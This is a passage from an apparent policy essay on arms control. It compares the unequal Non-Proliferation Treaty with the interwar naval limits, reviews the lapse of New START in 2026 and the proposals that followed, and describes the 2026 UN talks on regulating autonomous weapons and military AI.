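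The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. States were also more likely to join the treaty if they already did not want the weapon. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each state already was to commit to the treaty, and they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. No statistical correction can fully establish what a government would have done without the treaty, but their finding is hard to explain if the treaty only attracted countries that had no interest in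 the bomb.

### States that refused, and one that left

India objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped new countries from getting the bomb but did nothing to stop the five recognised nuclear powers from building more. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Brazil stayed out of the treaty for decades on similar grounds, and João Augusto de Araújo Castro, one of its leading diplomats, described it in 1971 as part of a "freezing of world power".

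India was motivated by security as well as principle. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Pakistan then followed India. Still, staying out of the treaty did India little lasting damage. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, exempted it from their rule against civilian nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. The exemption gave India much of what the treaty's members had received for giving up the bomb.

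Brazil's case ended differently. Brazil and its neighbour and rival Argentina both had suspicious nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other on equal terms. After that arrangement had worked, both joined the NPT, an unequal global treaty, later in the decade.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. Their samples showed that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and finally left in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty did not prevent this, but inspections gave other governments more than a decade's warning. The Biological Weapons Convention never provided such warning about Soviet germ weapons. North Korea justified leaving mainly by citing American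 hostility rather than its rank in the treaty.

Members meet about every five years to review the NPT. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed text, the third such failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

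Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute, and argues that the meetings should not focus on such issues. On this view, the treaty is working better than its conferences. But Iran's complaint concerned the treaty's central bargain, because two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities that a non-nuclear member had opened to inspectors. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

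The five have also given the others reason to complain. In *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, campaign groups told the conference that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting Article VI. China is expanding its arsenal, France has announced an increase, and all five are spending heavily on new weapons. The longer record is more mixed, since the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly through American and Russian cuts.

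### Why one lasted 14 years and the other more than fifty

The naval treaty depended more on its resentful member, Japan, than the NPT did on any of its own. Britain and the United States saw no sense in limiting their battleships unless Japan did too, so Japan's exit alone could end the system. The NPT survived North Korea's withdrawal. India and Pakistan, its angriest critics with serious nuclear ambitions, had never joined, so they could not bring it down by leaving.

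NPT members without nuclear weapons also benefit from their neighbours not having them, whatever they think of the five recognised nuclear powers. Japan had no comparable interest in keeping France and Italy at 175,000 tons. Its main gain from the 1922 treaty was a limit on the United States, which its admirals no longer valued by the 1930s.

The NPT's wording may also have helped. It promises that the inequality will end, however slowly the five have acted on that promise, while the naval treaty gave Japan no way to raise its ratio from three to five. The naval limits also had an expiry date, so each power had to decide again whether to accept its rank, whereas the NPT's members extended their treaty indefinitely in 1995. And a government could tell its public that nuclear weapons were immoral and that the country was better off without them, which Japan's leaders could never have said about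 battleships.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences explains why one treaty outlasted the other. American power shaped both. Washington protected many of the states that gave up the bomb and threatened to abandon others that wanted it, and a treaty with the same text but no such backing might have failed. The comparison does rule out the simple objection that states will not tolerate an unequal treaty for long, since most have tolerated the Non-Proliferation Treaty for two generations. An unequal treaty is most likely to fail when a state it ranks lower is strong enough to compete and sees its rank as an insult.

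### Who would a limit on military AI hold back?

The answer depends on how negotiators set the limit. Suppose a leading state has 100 units of computing power for military AI, a follower has 20, and both would expand by 50% a year without a limit.

| Rule | Leader after five years | Follower after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 759 | 152 |
| Both stay at today's level, as in a naval ratio | 100 | 20 |
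| The leader keeps what it has and the follower gives up its own, as in the NPT | 100 | 0 |
| The same cap of 100 for both | 100 | 100 |

With no limit, the ratio stays at five to one while the absolute gap grows from 80 units to about 607. Under the common cap, the follower catches up in about four years. Only the two middle rules formally keep the follower behind, and negotiators don't have to choose either one.

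Even equal rules can preserve an existing lead, though. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to stop producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, arguing that a halt that ignored existing stocks would lock in India's larger one. A pause in training military AI would likewise keep a state that had started late behind, because the leader would keep the models it had already trained.

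Rules about conduct raise less of a problem. A promise to keep software from launching nuclear weapons requires no sacrifice from a state that has none. A duty to test autonomous weapons thoroughly applies to every state, but a rich country with test ranges and engineers can meet it more easily. A broad ban on autonomous weapons could hurt some weaker states most, because cheap drones that find their own way to a target are among the few advanced weapons they can afford in large numbers.

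An NPT-style division into haves and have-nots would also be hard to enforce. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that governments closely guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development and much of what they make is fairly easy to copy. He thinks the NPT's more useful lesson is the stigma it helped attach to nuclear weapons. A stigma can apply to everyone equally, which makes it easier to defend to countries that are behind in AI.

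### What governments outside the lead have said

India's position on military AI resembles its position on the NPT. In the early years of the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, it said controls should not widen the technology gap between states. It has since called a new treaty premature, and in 2023 it was one of the few countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons. India has a large software industry and a growing defence industry, so it has more to lose from an early limit than most developing countries do.

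China objects to unequal access to AI. Its December 2021 position paper on military AI called on states, especially the largest, not to seek absolute military advantage. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative said all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed technological monopolies and exclusive blocs, clearly aiming at American limits on exports of advanced chips. China is also one of the two leading AI powers, so its claim to speak for countries left behind is partly self-interested.

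Pakistan is far behind both and wants limits. In 2013 it was among the first governments to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and ten years later it proposed a treaty text at the CCW. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the fighting with India that May had been the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous munitions against another. India would see that fighting differently, but Pakistan has good reason to want a rule because its richer neighbour is likely to win an arms race.

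Many smaller states have taken the same side. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons in the Belén Communiqué of February 2023. Caribbean states repeated the call that September, and West African states did so in Freetown in April 2024. These governments also want to protect their access to the technology. In their 2019 guiding principles, CCW members agreed that no measures should hamper the peaceful use of autonomous systems, a provision similar to the NPT's promise on civilian nuclear power.

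Most weaker countries have supported limits on autonomous weapons, which suggests that limits on AI do not mainly serve the strong. Official statements are an imperfect guide to interests, since a government gives up little by supporting a ban on weapons it does not have and does not expect to buy soon. But the pattern matches the earlier treaties, where the sharpest objections came from Japan and India, both rising powers with a realistic hope of a higher rank.

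### Does having no treaty help the weak?

Supporters of limits reply that having no treaty also entrenches inequality, because the leaders go on building and poorer states cannot keep pace. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, made this argument about the naval ratio. He had seen American factories and oilfields, and he thought that without a treaty the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three, as American wartime production later confirmed. In the 1920s, however, Congress would probably not have paid for such a fleet, so the argument holds only if the leader is willing to build as well as able to.

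The leading powers are willing to race in military AI. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request for autonomy alone exceeded Pakistan's entire military spending in 2024, which was about $10 billion. Export controls already rank countries by which chips they may buy, and the countries allowed the least never agreed to those controls. A state that is outspent and restricted in this way gains little from being free to race.

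The reply is much weaker for a state that is catching up. If the follower in the table doubled its computing power every year while the leader grew by 50%, it would catch up in under six years. A freeze at today's levels would prevent that, so the follower would have good reason to reject it or to sign and cheat. The reply also fails for cheap systems. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy than Russia's, has used inexpensive guided drones to offset some of Russia's advantages, and a limit on such drones would have hurt it more than a limit on large data centres.

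Even where the reply holds, it is about fairness more than safety. More equal forces are not always more stable. India and Pakistan are closer to nuclear parity than they were in 1990, and they have had several dangerous crises since. A government deciding whether to accept a lower rank has to weigh the insult against the arms race it would otherwise face. Katō Tomosaburō judged this correctly in 1921, but his successors abandoned the limits he had accepted.

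## The end of New START in February 2026: what happened when an imperfect treaty lapsed

New START was the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It set the same limits for both countries, so neither had a grievance like Japan's against the naval ratio. It expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. By then Russia had stopped participating in inspections and data exchanges, and the US government no longer thought the limits worth keeping on those terms.

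### What the treaty limited

The treaty took effect in 2011 for ten years, and Presidents Biden and Putin used its single five-year extension in 2021. As the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 launchers (land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers). The treaty also limited each country to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers in total, because a country with many spare launchers could have expanded its deployed force quickly.

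Satellite images could be used to count silos, submarines and bombers, but they didn't show how many warheads a missile carried. The United States and Russia therefore exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted the covered objects on its front end.

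Random checks of this kind are much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner declared, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and 20 checks would have an 88% chance. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance with ten checks would be less than 10%.

### How it decayed

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported the following month that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces. A day later, Moscow said it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data in return.

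The last figures the United States and Russia exchanged date from September 2022, when Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, on 540 launchers. In January 2025 the State Department, which had no inspections to draw on, said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit during 2024. It thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year, but had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above it.

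For its last three years, New START was unverified, but both sides roughly kept to its limits. Russia openly broke its duty to allow verification, so the breach did not give the United States false confidence.

The INF Treaty of 1987 had a worse end. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them under inspection. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that debris from Russian strikes in Ukraine confirmed in early 2026 that Russia had used the missile there.

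That is a clear case of evasion, though it came to light after inspections had ended. What followed also shows the risk of judging New START's expiry too soon. Ten months after the INF Treaty ended, little was visible beyond two American test flights. By the end of 2024, the United States had sent a launcher for formerly banned missiles to the Philippines, and Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Putin had offered a moratorium on deploying such missiles, but NATO dismissed it because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia dropped the moratorium in August 2025.

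### An offer without an answer

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the deadline passed without a formal American reply. Kristensen and colleagues cite a later statement in which Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal".

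The argument for letting the treaty lapse is much like the general case against weak agreements. Trump said that Russia was "grossly" violating it and that American experts should work on a better one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), pointed out that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023 and that a treaty needs at least two parties. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, objected that it left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States.

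These are fair criticisms of the treaty, but they don't show that the United States was better off without its limits. Russia's violation mainly concerned verification, and Putin was offering to keep the caps as long as Washington did. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team, told senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both countries began adding warheads.

American and Russian representatives reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Lewis and Stein (2026) argued in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* that such a deal would leave each side to decide for itself what counted as a strategic weapon. When the six months ran out in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that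 no dialogue was under way.

### What each side has done since

Both countries have thousands of warheads in storage, and many of their missiles carry fewer than they could. The Federation of American Scientists estimated what each could add:

| Weapon | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs and missiles for bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
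| Warheads on submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically | 200–300 | Many months |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Probably years |

Shortly before the treaty expired, Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. There is no public evidence that either has started. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament in February that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. In May, Kristensen and colleagues judged that Russia still appeared to be below those limits. Even Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, did not allege an American build-up when he criticised Washington in July. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026), he said the United States was not yet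 talking about adding warheads, only declaring itself ready to use its stored ones and to convert aircraft back to a nuclear role.

The United States began preparing before the treaty lapsed. The US Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each missile submarine to comply with New START, and a law passed in July 2025 gave it $62 million to start reopening them in March 2026. DiNanno also reminded other governments in February that the United States had spare nuclear capacity.

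This restraint may have little to do with Putin's offer. Both countries are struggling to replace the weapons they already have. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that America's next land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost estimate, while Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule. Loading extra warheads would take crews and money from these programmes. Loading every missile on a submarine to the maximum would also give commanders fewer options, because they could not fire a small number of warheads.

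Informal limits have outlasted formal ones before. The United States and the Soviet Union largely observed SALT II, which the Senate never approved, until the Reagan administration deliberately exceeded its limits in 1986. When an earlier START treaty expired in December 2009, the United States and Russia went 14 months without a replacement in force and did not start an arms race. But they were finishing New START then, and in 2026 they had no negotiations to protect. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that there were still none by late September.

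### What nobody outside can now count

The United States and Russia lost most of the information New START gave them in 2020 and 2023, before the treaty ended. Its expiry in 2026 removed the legal cap and any grounds for demanding that the checks resume. Comparing January with March 2026 would therefore greatly understate what the treaty once provided.

Outsiders cannot tell from the best public estimates whether Russia is above or below the old limit. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 is 46 above the limit even before counting bombers, although they also say that Russia appears to be below it. The discrepancy is small for an estimate of this kind, and 46 extra warheads would make almost no military difference.

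Poor data can also be mistaken for an arms race. Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of Russia's total stockpile to about 4,400 warheads in 2026, largely because US Strategic Command had published its own figure of about 4,600. Most of the apparent growth was a correction, but a planner in Washington who saw only the two annual totals could easily have taken it for new production. Inspections would have helped with only part of the problem, since New START never covered stored or short-range warheads.

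Extra warheads on submarines would be the hardest change to detect in deployed weapons. Lewis and Stein expected American submarines to return to sea with more warheads after the treaty expired, and pointed out that the Russians would not know. The absence of reports is therefore much better evidence about bombers and silos than about how many warheads a submarine's missiles carry.

### China's build-up

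China was never a party to New START, and its nuclear forces have grown quickly. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, and more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. They report that it is also building more missile submarines.

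The expiry cannot have caused China's build-up, since analysts found its new silo fields in 2021. Instead, the build-up influenced the expiry. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that China's 300 or more new silos are the main reason some Americans think 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers are too few. They want enough weapons to threaten those silos as well as Russia's forces. Rubio has called for any new agreement to include China.

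China was not a party to New START, which hardly mattered while its arsenal was small. As that arsenal grew, a limit that still suited the United States and Russia began to look like a handicap to Washington. The treaty could have survived Russian obstruction more easily if Washington had not also been thinking about China.

China has refused to join disarmament talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. It also dropped a dialogue with the United States after one meeting in November 2023, because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

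### Two sentences from Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the three countries' first summit. Xinhua published their declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of its four points deal with UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

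The statement by Trump, Xi and Putin contains no limits, timetable or plan for arms-control negotiations. Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three governments, with Britain and France, had already made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022. Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the earlier version went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the goal. The five governments have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing any limits.

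One possible sign of movement was that Xi, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), did not repeat China's condition that the others must cut first. An omission from a short speech is weak evidence of a new policy, and Trump had told Fox News that morning that China was asking the United States to give up 2,000 weapons.

### A limit of 700 launchers

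Two days after the summit, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at Middlebury College, proposed in *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) that each of the three presidents promise to stay at or below 700 deployed launchers, the old New START limit, as long as the other two do. The promise would be political, with no inspectors, and each country would publish a list of which of its weapons count.

He chose launchers because the three countries' launcher counts are much closer than their warhead counts. His figures are below, with an added last column showing how much room each country would have under the limit.

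| Country | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total | Room under 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (September 2022) | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (September 2022) | 310 | about 160 | up to 70 | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | 400 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 492 | about 208 |
| China, if every launcher is loaded | 550 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 642 | about 58 |

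The American and Russian numbers are four years old because the two countries haven't exchanged newer ones. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, a more recent table by Kristensen and colleagues, estimates that Russia has about 557 operational launchers, which would still be well below the treaty's limit.

The two rows for China show how the proposal works without inspectors. Satellite images can show a silo but not always whether it contains a missile. Under most limits, that would start an argument about cheating. Here, China is below 700 whether its silos are full or empty, so nobody has to look inside. The margin is not large, though, because five more of China's current submarines, which carry up to 12 missiles each, would raise the higher count to 702.

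It would also restrict the United States sooner than the table suggests. The 220 submarine missiles amount to 20 on each of 11 boats. If the navy reopened and filled the other four tubes on each boat, it would add 44 missiles and bring the American total to 703. Trump would have to give up part of a plan that Congress has already funded, or retire something else.

Lewis concedes that the limit would not cap warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' estimates imply that the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed warheads without adding many launchers. The 1972 agreement on missiles froze launchers but also left warheads uncapped, and both superpowers then fitted missiles with several warheads each, adding thousands in total.

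A cap that encouraged each country to put more warheads on a fixed number of land-based missiles could slow the arms race but make a crisis less stable. In Schelling's example, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground, so the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. If each missile carries three such warheads aimed at different silos, it destroys one and a half missiles on average, so whoever fires first comes out ahead. Submarines at sea reduce this danger because an attacker cannot easily find them.

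Definitions would cause trouble too. Some of the Chinese bombers on Lewis's list have a shorter range than American ones, and a government that writes its own list can leave out whatever is inconvenient. Still, the other governments would see the list and could refuse to accept it. Lewis wants only to buy time for talks before the United States plans a larger force, because such plans are hard to stop once governments have paid for them. For that purpose, a crude limit that all three could accept this year is probably more useful than a precise one that China would reject.

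Kimball prefers that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing launchers. This would close the biggest gap in Lewis's proposal. But outsiders could not check the warhead pledge by satellite, and China would have to stop far below the United States and Russia, which makes the freeze harder to agree on.

### Missiles and software

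Lewis's method depends on a physical link between what outsiders can count and what they fear. A long-range warhead is of little use without a missile or bomber to carry it. Military AI mostly lacks such a link. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi talked about human control of AI, but satellites could not confirm that either military practises it. The limits on drone size that Lamberth and Scharre suggest would be closer to the 700-launcher idea, although small drones are easy to hide in a warehouse.

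American and Russian planners can tolerate some uncertainty because the other side would need months to load its submarines and years to change its land-based missiles. But a software update could remove a promised restriction on drones overnight, so rivals would have more reason to prepare for the worst.

Setting the limit slightly above current levels, so that no country has to give anything up, would not work for long either. The United States is about 6% below the limit of 700 launchers, and new launchers take years to build. If a country's computing power for military AI grew by 50% a year, a 6% margin would last less than two months. Negotiators would have to either set the limit so high that it would do little at first, or ask countries to stop adding computing power almost immediately.

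The quiet months since February are also weak evidence that states can do without limits on AI. The United States and Russia lost a treaty after half a century of negotiating arms limits and counting and inspecting each other's weapons. Each still knows roughly what the other has, they share definitions that their officers used for years, and both planned their current forces around New START's numbers. Rivals in military AI have none of this. A fairer comparison would be the superpowers before 1972, when each guessed at the other's plans and both built fast.

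## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, and the option of a treaty without the major powers

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons, has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. Governments that want a treaty must now decide whether to write one without the countries furthest ahead in the technology.

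### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW dates from 1980. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. In November 2013 they agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons, and they held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that they then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend. In 2019 the members adopted 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for them. At the 2021 review conference, some governments wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the members agreed only to continue discussions.

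In 2023 the members gave the experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The wording was open enough for supporters of a treaty to read it as a first draft and for opponents to read it as a list of guidelines. Even this mandate was hard to agree on. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* describes a meeting at which delegates could not confirm the rules of procedure and reportedly argued over the mandate.

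The experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, working from a "rolling text" that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as they went. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, including 66 CCW members. Those 66 were just over half the membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objector could still block negotiations.

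### Ban some weapons, regulate the others

Most governments in the talks favour a two-part approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians where it would be used. They would regulate the others by limiting where, when and against what a commander may use them. This approach avoids a fight over banning all autonomous weapons. Such a ban would cover some ship defences that navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles.

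The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) shows how this would work. The table compares some of its provisions with what the experts adopted on 4 September 2026.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | In the September 2026 text |
|---|---|
| No use of systems that cannot comply with the laws of war | Kept, in weaker language |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Dropped |
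| No making, stockpiling or transferring of systems that cannot comply | Dropped |
| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Kept, as measures to apply where appropriate |
| No significant change to a mission by the system itself without a person's involvement | Dropped |
| New legal review after major modifications | Dropped |
| A way to deactivate the system | Kept, where feasible |
| Steps against biased data and excessive trust in the machine | Kept |
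| Responsibility stays with people | Kept |

Brazil argued that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, so leaving out the rule in the second row does not make such weapons legal. But without the rule, a government has no agreed wording to cite when it accuses another of using one.

In den Bosch himself removed the provision on making and stockpiling. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, he says that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" would have turned what many states regard as an existing duty into a suggestion. So he left the provision for possible future negotiations.

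The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats made more deletions the next day, removing requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that states take ethics into account, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. A Xinhua summary of that report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), adds that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted rules resemble ones in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. The United States had therefore already accepted them at home, in a document it can rewrite at any time, but objected to promising them to other countries.

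The adopted text does contain an agreed description of the weapon, which the talks had failed to produce for a decade. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the text excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing. Most of Ukraine's guided drones would probably be excluded, since the pilot picks the target before the software takes over. Lavender and Maven would be excluded too, because officers approve the strikes. Even if the text had been binding, it would not have covered most of the military AI used in the wars of 2022 to 2026.

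### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW decides by consensus, meaning that no member objects, so a single government can block a proposal without allies. It can also object to procedure, as Russia did on 16 November 2026, when it blocked the agenda on the first day of the review conference. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Governments arrived with very different plans for what should follow the experts' text. Nihon Jiji Shimbun compared them with the result:

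| Plan | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

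*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account available of the drafting on the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and proposed an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

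The experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, and must write an instrument by consensus, building on their September text. They will examine how existing law applies, what would help states carry it out, and whether it needs developing. Their 2028 report must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it.

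Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that the members had agreed to launch work on an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes him alongside campaigners who called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are accurate. The new mandate is progress because members are now to write the whole document, whereas their 2023 task was to list elements. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and members made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

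It is odd that Russia fought so hard over this, because it could have let the others negotiate a new protocol and avoided being bound by declining to ratify it. Part of the explanation may be bureaucratic, since its delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. But a government that blocks a treaty it need not join probably expects the treaty to harm its interests even if it stays out. That harm might be stigma, since India asked the other members in September to avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies".

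### Where governments stand

The clearest source for most positions is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the experts finished.

Russia told that meeting it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the laws of war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. The United States praised the September text and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. In a paper dated 4 November, it argued for a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Israel stressed that the experts' report left the nature of any future rules open.

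China spoke only briefly in September, supporting further rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept. Its position is clearer in a 2022 paper, in which it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features that define them, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it can learn to exceed what people expect of it. A weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban and still build almost anything it plans to.

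India wants long, structured discussions and opposes parallel talks elsewhere. It has objected since the talks began that rules could hold back countries that are still catching up. Ukraine did not speak at the September meeting, and in 2024 it abstained on a General Assembly resolution about these weapons. It has an obvious reason for caution, since Russian jamming means it needs drones that can finish an attack on their own.

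European governments are divided over a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed treaty negotiations. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that mixes binding and political parts. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, then added that it would work with anything that got consensus. Germany called the September text an excellent result and asked for work on a "meaningful instrument". Italy and Spain praised the text without explicitly demanding a treaty, and Britain wanted a way forward with broad support. Britain, France and Germany thus care a good deal about keeping the United States in the talks.

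The seven states that proposed negotiations were blunter. Austria said another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days if members merely renewed the old one. Mexico and New Zealand wanted negotiations to settle the gaps in the text, and Brazil wanted them to produce a binding protocol.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the laws of war, told delegates that the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that a treaty was the only sensible next step. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, and to restrict most others. In a paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Under that rule, autonomous weapons could still target tanks but not infantry. JURIST's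 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that after the conference the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

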